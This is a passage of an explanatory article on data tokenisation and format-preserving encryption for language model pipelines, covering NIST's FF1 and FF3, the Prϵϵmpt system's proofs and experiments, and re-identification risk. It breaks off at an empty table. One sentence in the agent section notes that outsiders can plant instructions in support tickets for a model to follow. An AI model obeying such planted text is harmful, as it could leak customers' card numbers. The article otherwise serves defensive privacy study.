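# Tokenisation and format-preserving encryption as protection for sensitive data in language model pipelines

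## What the techniques are and where they sit in a language model pipeline

Data tokenisation and format-preserving encryption (FPE) keep a sensitive value, such as a payment card number, out of computer systems that don't need it. Each replaces the value with a surrogate that an authorised system can exchange for the original. Shops and banks use these techniques so that most of their databases never hold a real card number. A thief who copies one of those databases then gets surrogates instead of card numbers. HashiCorp's *Tokenize data*, the documentation for one such product, presents this as a selling point.

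Organisations now apply the same methods to running text so they can give it to a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of writing to continue or answer the text it receives. Staff paste customer letters into a prompt (the text that goes to the model), and companies train models further on their own archives. The model often runs on another company's computers. *AI Tokens vs. Data Tokenization*, an explanation from the data security vendor ALTR, describes a surrogate as having "no exploitable meaning on its own". That is fair for a card number by itself, but the text people send to language models rarely consists of only a card number.

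### Two kinds of token

The word "token" has two unrelated meanings here. Before a language model processes text, software splits it into model tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. According to IEEE, the engineers' professional body, 50,000 entries are enough for most English text, with rare words split into smaller pieces. This step does not hide the text. Data tokenisation, which the same IEEE page describes, replaces a card number with a random surrogate and keeps the original in a guarded table called the vault. The surrogate has no mathematical relation to the card number, so the original can be recovered only through the vault. If a sixteen-digit surrogate is then sent to a language model, the software splits it into several model tokens, just as it would the real card number.

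Vendors also disagree about what "tokenisation" covers in its security sense. HashiCorp lists tokenisation and FPE as separate modes. Google Cloud's documentation uses "tokenization" as another word for pseudonymisation and applies it to everything its tool produces with a cryptographic key, including FPE output. A buyer who hears that a product "tokenises" data therefore does not know whether it uses a vault or a key.

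### A support ticket and five ways to treat it

Take a fictional case. Helen Marrick is the harbour master of Port Carrow, a coastal town of 4,000 people, and she writes to a firm that sells boat parts:

> Hello, Helen Marrick here, born 14 March 1971. You charged my card 4111 1111 1111 1111 twice for the same order. I am the harbour master in Port Carrow and could not write sooner, because my husband had his heart operation on 9 September. Please refund one payment. Helen Marrick

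Replacement starts with a detector, software that finds sensitive values in free text. Suppose the firm sets its detector to look for names, birth dates and card numbers. It finds the name twice, and the birth date and card number once each. The firm then chooses what to put in their place.

| Technique | What a reader might see | Can anyone reverse it? | Who holds the means? | Do repetitions stay visible? |
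|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction | a black bar | No | Nobody | No |
| Typed placeholder | NAME_1, CARD_1 | Only if the firm keeps a list | Holder of the list | Yes with numbered labels, no with a bare NAME |
| Random surrogate with a vault | 7302 9918 4456 0127 | Yes | Whoever may query the vault | Yes, unless the vault issues a new surrogate each time |
| Made-up name | Joan Pellew | Only if the firm keeps a list | Holder of the list | Yes, if one name always gets the same substitute |
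| Format-preserving ciphertext | 5918 0364 7721 9045 | Yes | Whoever holds the key | Yes, under the same key and tweak |

Redaction reveals the least, but it also removes the most information the model could use. *Prϵϵmpt* (Roy Chowdhury, Glukhov and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for cleaning prompts before they leave the user's computer, and gives the example of a request for all bank accounts with a balance above $2,000. The model cannot answer this request if the software has blacked out the accounts or the balances. A typed placeholder preserves the kind of information it replaces, so a model drafting a reply to Marrick still has the information that she wrote about a card. A made-up name reads more naturally, and if the detector misses a real name, a reader cannot easily tell it from the invented ones. However, an invented name such as Joan Pellew may belong to a real person.

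Format-preserving encryption (FPE) exists because the output of ordinary encryption does not fit the fields in old databases. *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin and Mouha, 2025), a draft from NIST, the US standards institute, explains that ordinary encryption can turn a nine-digit US social security number into a number too long for its field. FPE uses a secret key to map each nine-digit number to another nine-digit number, which fits the same field.

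Roy Chowdhury and colleagues prefer FPE to a lookup table partly because a key is small, whereas the table grows with every new value, each user needs a separate one, and it still stores the data that the firm wanted to protect. However, a firm with a lookup table can permanently break the link to one customer by deleting a row, which it cannot do if a single key covers all customers. A thief who steals that key can also decrypt every surrogate they have collected.

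The last column of the table matters because deterministic replacement, which always gives a value the same surrogate, lets an analyst count one customer's tickets without learning who she is, but also lets anyone else link those tickets. Google Cloud gives an example using medical records in which patient 43789 appears twice. FPE changes the number to 47222 in both rows, so a reader can tell that the person with diabetes in one row has heart disease in the other. Google warns in its documentation that repeated data raises the risk of re-identification, the linking of a record back to a particular person. Its keyed hashing option can't be reversed, but it leaves repetitions just as visible.

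The remedy is a tweak, an extra input that need not be secret and that makes the same value encrypt differently in different places. With the diagnosis code as the tweak, patient 43789 becomes 18954 in one row and 76368 in the other. A patient with the same code in two rows still gets the same surrogate in both, and preventing that requires a tweak unique to each row, such as the record number. Dworkin and Mouha illustrate the risk with payment cards. If a shop encrypts only the middle six digits of 100 million cards, about 100 cards will share each possible middle. Without varying tweaks, those 100 cards also share one ciphertext, so anyone who learns the middle digits of one learns them for all 100. The ten digits that stay readable make a good tweak.

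In Google's product, however, the tweak refers to a column in a table, and a support ticket has no columns. In free text processed under a single key, the surrogate for Marrick therefore tends to be the same in every ticket she has sent. To restore the originals later, Google's software has to find the surrogates among the ordinary words, so it requires a label in front of each one. The label shows every reader what kind of value was replaced.

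### What stays in the text

With typed placeholders, Marrick's ticket looks like this:

> Hello, NAME_1 here, born DATE_1. You charged my card CARD_1 twice for the same order. I am the harbour master in Port Carrow and could not write sooner, because my husband had his heart operation on 9 September. Please refund one payment. NAME_1

The detector worked as intended, but the ticket still includes her job, her town and the operation. Port Carrow has only one harbour master, so anyone who looks up the harbour office can identify who wrote the ticket and learn that her husband has a heart condition. Using FPE or a vault instead of placeholders would not change this.

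Privacy specialists distinguish direct identifiers, such as a full name or passport number, which identify a person on their own, from quasi-identifiers, which do so only in combination with other details. *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a consultation draft from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of Europe's privacy regulators, gives the example of a street camera that shows many people wearing black suits and many walking dogs, but only one person doing both. Marrick's name and card number are direct identifiers. Her date of birth, "harbour master" and "Port Carrow" are quasi-identifiers. Of these three, the firm happened to put only her date of birth on its detector's list.

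The US health department, HHS, describes similar cases in its guidance on removing identities from medical records. In one, a patient's record gives the occupation "former president of the State University", and HHS concludes that this together with almost any other detail, such as age or state, would clearly identify the patient. In another, which is close to the husband's case, a researcher recognises a relative in the data from a particular sequence of operations. The ticket never gives the husband's name, so the detector had nothing of his to find, yet the most sensitive fact in the text is about him.

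The firm could set its detector to remove places, jobs and all dates. Some of this is easy, but some depends on judgement that software may lack. In an HHS example, a patient's intake notes contain only the words "Newark, NJ", which could refer to the patient's home, a former doctor or the scene of a car accident. The guidance allows the phrase to stay.

EU data protection law distinguishes pseudonymised data from anonymous data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as reproduced in Mondaq's *New EU Pseudonymization Guidelines*, defines pseudonymisation as processing after which nobody can attribute the data to a specific person without additional information, which the organisation must keep separately and protect. EDPB (2025) gives a lookup table and a secret key as examples of such information, and these correspond to the vault and the FPE key. Under the same draft, data are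 anonymous only if the likelihood of identifying anyone is insignificant in practice, though it need not be zero, and the same data can be anonymous for one holder but not for another. The draft also distinguishes encryption from anonymisation, because encryption is by nature reversible.

Marrick's ticket with placeholders is plainly not anonymous. Whether it counts as pseudonymised is open to argument, because the missing information is on a town website, not in the firm's vault. According to the *De-Identification Handbook*, the European regulators' 2025 guidance extends pseudonymisation to quasi-identifiers, while the international standard ISO 20889 and a 2023 NIST publication use narrower meanings. Two firms can therefore both truthfully say that they pseudonymise their tickets, even if only one of them changes quasi-identifiers such as "harbour master".

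### Four routes through a language model

In the system of Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, a detector marks the sensitive values in a prompt, and software on the user's own machine replaces them. The model answers the altered text, and the same software then restores the original values in the answer, a step called detokenisation. With FPE, this step can introduce errors, because any sixteen digits decrypt to some other sixteen digits. If the answer contains a card number that was never in the prompt, the software may decrypt that too and replace it with a different one, unless it can check the answer against the original prompt.

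The adversary in that design is the model provider, who sees every prompt. Other people may also read the text. The EDPB draft's list includes rogue employees, neighbours, investigative journalists, intelligence agencies and criminals. In a language model pipeline, the main candidates are the provider, other users of the same system, insiders at the firm, outsiders who break in or send in text, and anyone who receives a dataset the firm releases. Neighbours rarely have access to the data, but in Port Carrow they would recognise the harbour master without any research.

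Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on an organisation's own texts. The firm exports several years of tickets, and detection and replacement run once over the whole export before training begins. The firm doesn't need to detokenise the data, because the model is learning how the firm answers complaints and nobody needs the card numbers back. It can therefore use a key that the software discards immediately. Google Cloud offers this option, but the same name then gets a different replacement in each request. Anything the detector misses goes into the training data, and the model may retain it.

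If the provider runs the training, it receives the export and can read the sentence about the harbour master. Once the model is in service, any user who can extract training text from it is a possible adversary. Edemacu and Wu (2024), in *Privacy Preserving Prompt Engineering*, treat this danger as fundamentally different from the exposure of a prompt, and surveys of the field tend to cover one or the other. If a firm publishes the cleaned tickets as a dataset, it cannot recall the copies, and readers can take as long as they like to compare the text with anything else they find.

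Retrieval leaves the model unchanged. A retriever searches a store of documents for passages relevant to a user's question, and a component that Edemacu and Wu call the generator puts them into the prompt with the instructions. The firm can replace values either when a ticket enters the store or when a passage leaves for the model. If it replaces them on entry, a thief who copies the store gets NAME_1 and the harbour master. If it waits until a passage leaves, the store still holds the originals, so the replacement protects the values only from the provider.

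If names are replaced on entry to the store, the software has to replace them with the same surrogates in searches. Otherwise, when an employee asks whether Helen Marrick has had her refund, the search won't match her name. Retrieval therefore pushes firms towards deterministic replacement, which links all of a customer's tickets through the same surrogate.

Detokenisation comes last, when the answer goes back to the employee. The adversary here may be someone whose question fetches Marrick's ticket, either a colleague with no reason to see the customer's file or, if the firm has put the assistant on its website, a stranger. The surrogates give no protection against this person if the software restores the originals for everyone who receives an answer, so the software has to check who is asking before restoring them.

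An agent is a language model that can also operate other software by writing calls to it, such as an instruction to a payment service to refund a card. Marrick's refund needs her real card number, but the model has only CARD_1, so an intermediary program swaps in the real number just before the call goes to the payment service. The service's reply may contain a name or an address, so detection and replacement have to run again before the model reads it. A task with a dozen calls gives the detector a dozen more chances to miss something.

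The provider receives the whole conversation with surrogates in it, and the payment service receives the real number because it needs it. If the intermediary writes its log after swapping surrogates for real numbers, any insider who can open the log can read those numbers. Outsiders also gain a new way to attack without breaking any encryption, because anyone can send a support ticket containing instructions that the model may follow. If the intermediary detokenises for every tool, a call to the wrong one, such as an e-mail service, sends Marrick's card number out of the firm.

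## What can be proved about encryption and surrogates

Proofs about encryption deal with an adversary, such as a model provider, who sees the surrogates but has neither the key nor access to the vault. Cryptographers can state fairly exactly what a surrogate reveals to that adversary. It depends largely on how many values the field could hold and on whether a repeated value gets the same surrogate each time. The proofs don't cover more complicated failures, such as a tool call that sends a real card number to the wrong service, which exposes the number however strong the encryption is.

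### How FF1 encrypts a card number

FF1 is the only FPE method left in the 2025 draft of NIST's standard. Its designers, Mihir Bellare, Phil Rogaway and Terence Spies, built it on the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a cipher that scrambles blocks of 128 bits under a secret key. FF1 uses AES to produce numbers that nobody can predict without the key, and adds them to the digits of the card number. It doesn't put the card number through AES directly because the result wouldn't fit the field.

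In the method Dworkin and Mouha describe, the software first cuts the string in two, so Marrick's card number becomes 41111111 and 11111111. (A nine-digit number is cut into parts of four and five digits.) In each of the ten rounds that follow, the software feeds the right half, the tweak and the round number into a function built from AES, which returns a very large number. The software adds this number to the left half and keeps only the last eight digits of the sum. The halves then swap places, so the next round changes the other half.

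Suppose the function returns a number ending in 70553210 in the first round. Then 41111111 + 70553210 = 111664321, and the last eight digits are 11664321. After the swap, the left half is 11111111 and the right half is 11664321. Nine more rounds mix the halves until every digit of the result depends on every digit of the input.

Decryption runs the rounds from last to first and subtracts where encryption added. This works because the half that went into the function is still on the left, unaltered. Whoever holds the key puts that half through the function again, gets the same 70553210, and subtracts it from 11664321. The result is negative, so the software adds 100,000,000 and recovers 41111111. The function never has to run backwards. Cryptographers call this arrangement a Feistel structure, and several older ciphers use it too.

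The tweak enters the function in every round, so a different tweak changes all ten of the added numbers. Dworkin and Mouha describe the tweak as a changeable part of the key. Each combination of key and tweak determines one shuffle of all the sixteen-digit numbers.

FF1 is meant to be a strong pseudorandom permutation, a shuffle that nobody can tell from a random one. In the definition, an adversary queries a machine that either runs FF1 under an unknown key or looks up its answers in a randomly shuffled table. The adversary may submit any values for encryption and any ciphertexts for decryption, choosing each in light of earlier answers. The cipher meets the definition if the adversary still can't tell which machine it is querying.

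Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, in the April 2025 version of their paper, rank several security goals as weaker than this one. Message privacy requires that a ciphertext reveal nothing except its format. Message recovery security requires only that it not reveal the whole message, so a ciphertext could reveal part of a card number and still meet this goal. They say most schemes in practice aim for one of these two, which can be achieved much more efficiently.

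Nobody has proved outright that ten-round FF1 is a strong pseudorandom permutation. According to Dworkin and Mouha, the designers argued that it should be one, based on earlier results on Feistel structures and the assumption that its AES-based function behaves like a random function. How well it meets that goal depends partly on how many pairs of original and encrypted values the adversary already has. The number of pairs became important once researchers looked at short fields.

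### Fields with too few possible values

Even a perfectly random permutation can't prevent a correct guess. A string of n symbols from an alphabet of r symbols has r^n possible values, so an adversary who makes g different guesses finds the right one with probability g / r^n. Dworkin and Mouha apply this to a nine-digit social security number, where a thousand guesses succeed with probability 1,000 / 1,000,000,000, or one in a million.

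The formula treats every string as equally likely, but real values seldom are. The telecoms company Ericsson raised this in *Comments on NIST 800-38G* (2025), its letter to NIST about the draft. The first six or eight digits of a card number identify the issuer, and the last is a check digit that depends on the others. If a shop encrypts the middle six digits and leaves the other ten readable, the check digit rules out nine in ten of the million possible middles, leaving a guesser with 100,000 candidates.

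Short fields have a second weakness, in the cipher itself. An adversary could plausibly learn the surrogates for a good part of a list of 44,000 dates, but will never collect a noticeable share of all possible 128-bit blocks. A customer who can both submit tickets and see the cleaned versions gets a few pairs of values and surrogates without further effort. Researchers found from 2016 onwards that on small domains an adversary with enough pairs could work out further values without the key, using a feasible amount of computation.

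NIST responded by raising the minimum domain size. The 2016 edition required a domain of at least 100 values and recommended a million, and the draft revision requires a million. Dworkin and Mouha cite an estimate by the cryptographer Viet Tung Hoang that, at that size, recovering one chosen value from FF1 would take at least 2^77 (about 150 billion trillion) items of data.

Marrick's card number has 10^16 possible strings, far above the minimum. Her birth date falls short, because 120 years contain only about 44,000 valid dates, less than a twentieth of the minimum. Five-digit postcodes, which other customers will put in their tickets, also fall short, with 100,000 values. A firm that follows the draft can't use FF1 to encrypt a birth date or a postcode alone.

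Roy Chowdhury and colleagues ran into the same limit with their system, Prϵϵmpt, which can't use FPE for country names because there are only 195. For personal names, their test software keeps a list of 1,000 first names and one of 1,000 surnames, turns each full name into a six-digit number, and encrypts that, which gives exactly a million combinations. If a name isn't on the lists, the software writes it over the last entry. "Marrick" would probably go in that way, and somebody would then have to keep the altered list until the answer comes back, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the system needs to store only a key. For sums of money, the software puts six nines in front before encrypting, so "6.07" came out as "7728491.89". They concede that a detector has difficulty recognising such odd values in the model's answer.

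Padding of this kind lifts a short value over the minimum, which helps against attacks on the cipher. It doesn't help much against guessing, because an adversary who knows the field holds a birth date still has only 44,000 dates to try. The output also no longer looks like a date, and preserving the format was the reason for choosing FPE.

### The removal of FF3

NIST has dropped two of its three FPE methods because of cryptanalysis. The first, FF2, never got past the draft stage. The National Security Agency advised NIST, in general terms only, that FF2 was weaker than intended, and NIST's cryptographers confirmed it. The March 2016 edition therefore approved only FF1 and FF3, the latter by Eric Brier, Thomas Peyrin and Jacques Stern.

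In 2017 Betül Durak and Serge Vaudenay published an attack that broke FF3 on small domains, and suggested shortening its tweak from 64 bits to 48. FF3's designers, in consultation with them, chose a different change with a 56-bit tweak. In 2019 NIST proposed this variant as FF3-1 in the first draft of a revision of *Block Cipher Modes of Operation*. The draft also made the million-value recommendation a requirement, in response to work by Hoang, Stefano Tessaro and Ni Trieu that applied to FF1 as well.

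The repair lasted two years, until 2021, when Tim Beyne found a weakness in how both FF3 and FF3-1 feed the tweak into successive rounds. FF1 doesn't have this weakness. Dworkin and Mouha therefore dropped FF3 altogether from the second draft in February 2025. They also banned floating-point arithmetic, the approximate kind that computers use for fractions, after Bleichenbacher traced a fault in Bouncy Castle, a cryptographic library, to rounding.

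NIST closed the comment period on 4 April 2025. In spring 2026 its website still listed the revision as a draft, and the latest final version was the 2016 edition, which includes FF3. Under NIST's usual terms, the older text stays in effect until the new one is complete. A vendor can therefore still cite a final NIST publication for FF3, though NIST has proposed withdrawing FF3 and explained why.

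A buyer also can't tell from the name FF1 which domain sizes a product permits. Dworkin and Mouha kept the name because only the permitted domain sizes have changed and the algorithm's outputs have not. A product may run FF1 on five-digit postcodes, as the 2016 edition allows, and its documentation would look the same as that of a product that refuses to.

The April 2025 Prϵϵmpt paper describes a prototype that still used FF3, two months after the draft had removed it, and that encrypted names over a domain of exactly one million values. The cipher would be easy to replace, but the system's formal guarantee assumes that the cipher is secure.

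### Random surrogates and the vault

The million-value minimum doesn't apply to random surrogates, which have no mathematical relation to the originals. A vault that always gives the same value the same surrogate, and never gives two values the same one, is a random shuffle filled in as values arrive. FF1 uses a key to imitate this kind of shuffle. Such a vault reveals anything a random shuffle would, such as when two originals are equal.

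With FPE, the firm has to guard a key. With a vault, security depends on who can copy the table, who may query it and whether the random numbers were really random. A thief who has copied an FPE key can use it unobserved, whereas anyone who queries a live vault has to go through software that can log and refuse requests. Some products marketed as tokenisation compute surrogates with a keyed function, which Ericsson mentions as one way to build them, so the firm has to guard a key there too.

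FF1 and vaults also handle errors differently. Ericsson points out that FF1 without padding provides no integrity, so nothing reveals whether somebody has altered a ciphertext. Language models sometimes miscopy long numbers. If a model changes one digit of an FF1 surrogate, the software still decrypts it to some number, and a refund may go to a stranger. A vault holding a million cards would almost certainly have no entry for the altered surrogate and would report an error. If the field has room, a firm can get the same warning with FF1 by adding fixed digits before encryption and checking for them after decryption.

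### What repeated surrogates reveal

Deterministic replacement links a customer's tickets, so a reader who identifies the writer of one has identified the writer of them all. Suppose Marrick writes to the firm five times in two years, and only one ticket contains the words "harbour master in Port Carrow". A reader who recognises her from that phrase can also connect her to whatever she mentioned in the other four about her health, money or family.

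An adversary can also learn from counting. A surrogate appears as often as the value it replaces, so if a third of a firm's customers live in the town where it has its shop, the most common surrogate in the town field almost certainly stands for that town. The adversary doesn't need the key for this, only a rough idea of how the real values are distributed. Names and card numbers are fairly safe from counting because few of them are much more common than the others. Fields with only a handful of values, such as diagnosis group or county, are much more exposed, and these are the fields that reveal something about a person.

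For this reason, Ericsson calls the security of FF1 with a fixed tweak "quite low" and doubts that it would meet the GDPR's standard for pseudonymisation. It also questions NIST's advice to use a card's ten readable digits as the tweak for the six hidden ones, because those digits never change and the same card would still always produce the same ciphertext. Ericsson recommends a tweak that is independent of the value.

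The two positions address different risks. The draft's tweak stops one exposed card from exposing others with the same middle digits, but it does not hide that one customer's card appears in five tickets. A tweak based on the ticket number would hide that and still give Marrick one consistent surrogate within a single ticket, but the firm could no longer search its cleaned archive for everything she wrote. Ericsson suggests frequently refreshed random surrogates where a firm can't vary the tweak, but they have the same drawback.

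### The privacy game in Prϵϵmpt

The results so far concern one field at a time, but a prompt is a whole text with sensitive values scattered through it. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues define privacy for that case as a game between an adversary and the system, the form cryptographers generally use.

The system draws a secret key and tosses a coin. The adversary then writes any two prompts. The system cleans the first prompt if the coin lands heads and the second if it lands tails, and returns the result. The adversary has to say which prompt it came from. Blind guessing wins half the time, so the adversary's advantage is twice the probability of winning, minus one. An advantage of 0 means the cleaned prompt was no help, and an advantage of 1 means the adversary is always right.

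Without a further rule, an adversary could win the game by submitting a recipe and a support ticket, which are easy to tell apart. The system therefore refuses any pair whose members differ in their leakage, meaning everything the cleaned text is allowed to reveal. A leakage function computes this from the prompt. When redaction cleans "My age is 26", the leakage is "My age is [ ]". A system that encrypts values may also leak their length.

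For Marrick's ticket, the leakage includes all the text surrounding her name, birth date and card number. An adversary may submit her ticket alongside one from Joan Pellew, but both must mention the harbour master, Port Carrow and the husband's operation in exactly the same words. If the adversary's advantage is close to zero, the cleaned ticket by itself gives almost no help in deciding between the two names. The guarantee doesn't cover the sentence that lets anyone look up the name, because that sentence is part of the leakage.

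Repetition must also count as leakage. Suppose one version of the ticket is signed with the name that opens it and another is signed with a different name. Under a single key and tweak, the first version contains the same surrogate twice and the second contains two different surrogates, so the adversary can always tell them apart. The published proof requires only that the two prompts have the same wording and the same types of sensitive values, so it allows this pair. Its conclusion about encrypted values holds if the leakage function also records which values are equal.

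Prϵϵmpt sorts sensitive values into two categories. It assumes that the model needs only the format of values such as names, card numbers and passport numbers, and encrypts them with FPE under the user's own key. The model may have to calculate with ages, salaries and medical measurements, so Prϵϵmpt adds random noise to these instead. An encrypted salary of 7,728,491, for example, would ruin a savings plan.

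### Differential privacy and a noisy age

Noise comes with its own kind of guarantee. Differential privacy (DP) limits how much the output of a randomised computation can depend on one person's data. Write M for the computation, x and x′ for two inputs that differ only in that person's data, and O for any set of possible outputs. M satisfies DP with parameter ε (epsilon) if, for every such choice,

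Pr[M(x) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ O].

When ε is small, the two probabilities are nearly equal, so someone who sees the output learns little about which input produced it. In local DP, the version for single values, x and x′ are any two values a person might have, such as two ages.

Ordinary differential privacy (DP) would make an age useless for most questions, since 20 and 80 would have to produce nearly the same outputs. Metric DP relaxes this requirement by replacing e^ε with e^(ε·d), where d is the distance between the two values. Nearby ages stay hard to tell apart, but distant ones can produce clearly different outputs. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues justify this by arguing that whether somebody is young or middle-aged is less sensitive than their exact age.

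Their mechanism replaces the true value x with a value i, chosen with probability proportional to e^(−ε·|x − i|/2). The true value is always the most likely result, and nearer values are more likely than distant ones. Their translation tests used ε = 1 and ages from 10 to 99. Marrick is 55, so at that setting the software would leave her age unchanged about 24 per cent of the time and put it within five years of the truth about 94 per cent of the time.

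If a prompt contains several such numbers, the software divides ε equally among them, so the total stays within the limit the user chose. This can reduce accuracy unnecessarily when the numbers depend on one another. "I am 25, I was born in 2000, I am 25 years old" states one fact three times, but by default each number gets a third of ε and its own noise, so the three may contradict one another. The user can mark the values as dependent with a note called a helper string, and the software then adds noise once and derives the other two. It can't remove the noise afterwards, so a noisy age in the model's answer stays noisy.

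### The bound on the adversary's advantage

Theorem 2 of the paper is meant to combine the two halves. In the April 2025 version, the adversary's advantage is at most e^(l·ε) + negl(κ), where l is the largest difference between corresponding numbers in the two prompts, κ measures the strength of the encryption, and negl(κ) is small enough to ignore in practice.

This bound is vacuous because its first term, e^(l·ε), is at least 1 whenever l and ε are non-negative, as they are here, and an adversary's advantage cannot exceed 1 by definition. The theorem as printed would therefore hold even for a system that sent every prompt unaltered. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues kept the same bound in a later version, presented at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) in February 2026.

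One step of the proof replaces a probability with 1, its largest possible value, when bounding the adversary's chance of winning, and this makes the later bounds too loose. The underlying guarantee is sound, and a standard argument gives a tighter bound from it. If two inputs satisfy the metric DP inequality, the advantage in telling them apart is at most (e^(l·ε) − 1) / (e^(l·ε) + 1), which is always below 1.

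With ε at 1, this limits an adversary's advantage to at most 0.46 for two ages one year apart and 0.9999 for two ages ten years apart. The mechanism does somewhat better than this guarantee. Away from the ends of the range, the best possible adversary has an advantage of about 0.24 in telling 55 from 56, and about 0.92 in telling 55 from 65. So the noise makes it hard to distinguish ages a year or two apart but leaves ages ten years apart easy to distinguish, which is roughly what metric DP is designed to do.

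The result is stronger for encrypted values. If two prompts differ only in names, card numbers and other encrypted values, the proof bounds the adversary's advantage by negl(κ) alone. This is the useful part of the theorem for a support ticket like Marrick's. As already mentioned, it requires that the cipher be secure on the domain in question and that the leakage include repetitions.

The proof also assumes a perfect detector, one that finds every sensitive value. Cryptographic proofs often make assumptions like this so that each component can be analysed separately. The NDSS version adds Theorem 4, which covers detectors that miss some of the values. It includes the missed values in the leakage function and reaches the same bound. If the detector misses Marrick's signature, the provider receives her name in plain text, and the theorem still holds because it doesn't guarantee that anything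 in the leakage stays hidden. The paper warns that users who ignore such limitations could get a false sense of safety.

### What the definitions leave out

Prϵϵmpt protects values that are sensitive on their own. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues argue that this is the right place to start, since a thief can use a card number without reading the rest of the prompt. They leave risks that arise from context to future work. Their example is the sentence "My neighbor is in an abusive marriage", in which no single word is sensitive. To protect it, a system would have to work out what the secret is, who already knows it and in which settings sharing it would do no harm. They don't think anyone can yet do this in a general way without making the answers worse.

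In a footnote to the passage that recommends FPE for cleaning data, NIST cryptographers Dworkin and Mouha warn that removing personal information from a database, "whether by FPE or other methods", doesn't necessarily give strong assurance against re-identification. They cite a study of credit card metadata in support.

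## Experiments on prompts: finding the sensitive values and keeping answers useful

The proofs assume that the software has found every sensitive value, and they don't cover the quality of the model's answers. Researchers test both by counting how many sensitive values the detector finds and comparing answers to cleaned prompts with answers to the originals. Good results on these tests don't show that a cleaned prompt hides its writer's identity. Testing that requires trying to identify the writer.

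### Translation

Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tested Prϵϵmpt on four tasks. The first was to translate 50 English sentences into German and 50 into French. Most contained one or two names, ages or sums of money. Prϵϵmpt replaced these values, a model translated the result, and software put the original names and sums back. The researchers scored the translations with BLEU, a measure from 0 to 1 of how closely the wording matches a human translation.

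Replacing sensitive values with surrogates hardly changed the scores. On German sentences with names, GPT-4o scored 0.287 with the originals and 0.278 with surrogates. Its score fell by at most 0.017 for any kind of value in either language, and some of Gemini 1.5's scores rose. Differences this small mean little with so few sentences and with models that word their answers differently each time.

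However, the added noise makes about three in four ages come back wrong, and BLEU barely reflects this because one wrong number has little effect on a sentence's score. GPT-4o's score on French sentences with ages only fell from 0.480 to 0.479. A wrong age would matter more than this small drop suggests to someone who needed a medical letter translated.

The researchers also restored names and sums from a stored list of replacements, so they did not test finding and decrypting the surrogates in the translation, a step where several kinds of error occur.

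### Preserved and broken formats

In the second task, GPT-4 answered questions about a short document in the prompt, as in the last step of a retrieval system. The researchers didn't test the search step. GPT-4 also wrote the test material. Twenty questions were about which of two credit card balances was higher, and 30 were about a detail of an online order, such as the arrival date. Prϵϵmpt encrypted names, card numbers and postcodes, added noise to sums of money, and used the same surrogate for a value in the document and in the question. GPT-4 answered every question correctly.

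GPT-4 also detected the sensitive values in this test. A firm that wants to hide data from the model's provider can't use this setup, because the provider would receive the original text before the values were protected.

The researchers then checked whether the format of the surrogates matters. They made 31 further cases in which the answer was a sensitive value from the document, such as a card number, and replaced the values in three ways:

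| Surrogate | Correct answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| FPE, same format as the original | 31 of 31 | 100% |
| Ordinary AES, a random string of 16 bytes | 22 of 31 | 70.97% |
| Random value in the wrong format, such as eight digits for a five-digit postcode | 24 of 31 | 77.42% |

Roy Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that preserving the format is crucial. The gap is probably real, but 31 cases can't show that FPE is free of errors. A system that got one answer in eleven wrong would still have about a 5 per cent chance of a perfect score on them. The comparison also leaves out random surrogates in the correct format, which a vault can issue, and typed placeholders such as CARD_1. The results therefore support keeping the format but give no reason to prefer encryption to a vault.

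GPT-4 dates from 2023, and GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3, which were used for most of the rest, date from 2024. The paper's February 2026 version adds newer models to its comparison of detectors but keeps these results. Current models are much stronger and may well copy an awkward string more reliably, so the 71 and 77 per cent figures are poor guides to how they would perform.

### Long summaries and financial reports

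The third task tested longer texts, which give the model more to keep track of. The researchers used summaries of books and films, 534 words long on average, with questions about the plot. Prϵϵmpt encrypted the characters' names, and the researchers measured how similar in meaning each answer was to the one the same model gave from the original summary. GPT-4o scored 0.934, Gemini 1.5 scored 0.849 and Llama 3 scored 0.839. By comparison, an answer to an unrelated question scored about 0.15, and GPT-4o's answers scored 0.523 when the names were left encrypted.

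A score of 0.934 means that the answers agreed closely, not that they were correct. GPT-4o's answers from encrypted summaries scored 0.510 against the test's short reference answers. The researchers give no matching figure for its answers from the originals, so it's hard to say whether encryption made the answers less accurate.

They also ran the test on Papillon, a system in which a small model on the user's computer rewrites the question to remove personal details. Papillon scored 0.854, but 80 per cent of its rewritten questions still named a character. GPT-4o could often answer them without the summary, because the plots are on Wikipedia. Prϵϵmpt's score should be treated with caution for the same reason, since a model that already knows a story may need less help from the text than it would with Marrick's letters, which no model has read before.

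The fourth task used questions that required calculations from company reports. Prϵϵmpt added noise to every figure except the years, and the error in GPT-4o's answers grew with the noise. The median error was zero without noise, 2.4 per cent at ε = 2, 4.1 per cent at ε = 1, 7.8 per cent at ε = 0.5 and 40 per cent at ε = 0.1, where the noise was strongest. An error of 4 per cent would be acceptable in a savings plan but not in a tax return.

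The median does not show the largest errors. At every setting, a quarter of the answers differed by about 99 per cent or more from GPT-4o's answers without noise. Some of this difference comes from the test itself, because many questions leave the sign or scale of the answer unclear. Even on the original reports, the worst quarter of answers were off by more than twelve times the correct value. The researchers suggest that noise may prevent such outliers, but the ambiguous questions seem to me to affect the results too much to settle that.

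### Encrypting clinical terms as well as names

Prϵϵmpt does not change ordinary words, so a provider could still read about the operation on Marrick's husband. *Selective Token-Level Cryptographic Redaction for Privacy-Preserving Clinical Deployment of Large Language Models* (Sheth, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes HERALD, a system that also encrypts diagnoses, drugs, procedures and test results. HERALD first reduces each sensitive word to its basic form, so that "tumors" becomes "tumor", then encrypts it, always in the same way, and puts markers around the result. With FPE, "fever" might become "4;cbP".

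No model starts with a learned meaning for "4;cbP", so the researchers fine-tuned models on the encrypted text. If "4;cbP" often appears in abstracts about infections, a model can learn that association without learning the original word. This only works because HERALD uses deterministic replacement.

They tested HERALD on three public datasets. One contains 14,438 medical abstracts to sort into five groups of disease. The other two contain four-option multiple-choice questions, about 20,000 from Indian medical entrance exams and 12,723 from the US medical licensing exam. For each dataset, they compared plain text, text with every word encrypted, and text in which HERALD had encrypted only the sensitive words. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for one model per task, with FPE as the encryption method. In the two exams, the answer options stayed readable.

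| Task and model | Plain text | Every word encrypted | Sensitive words encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|
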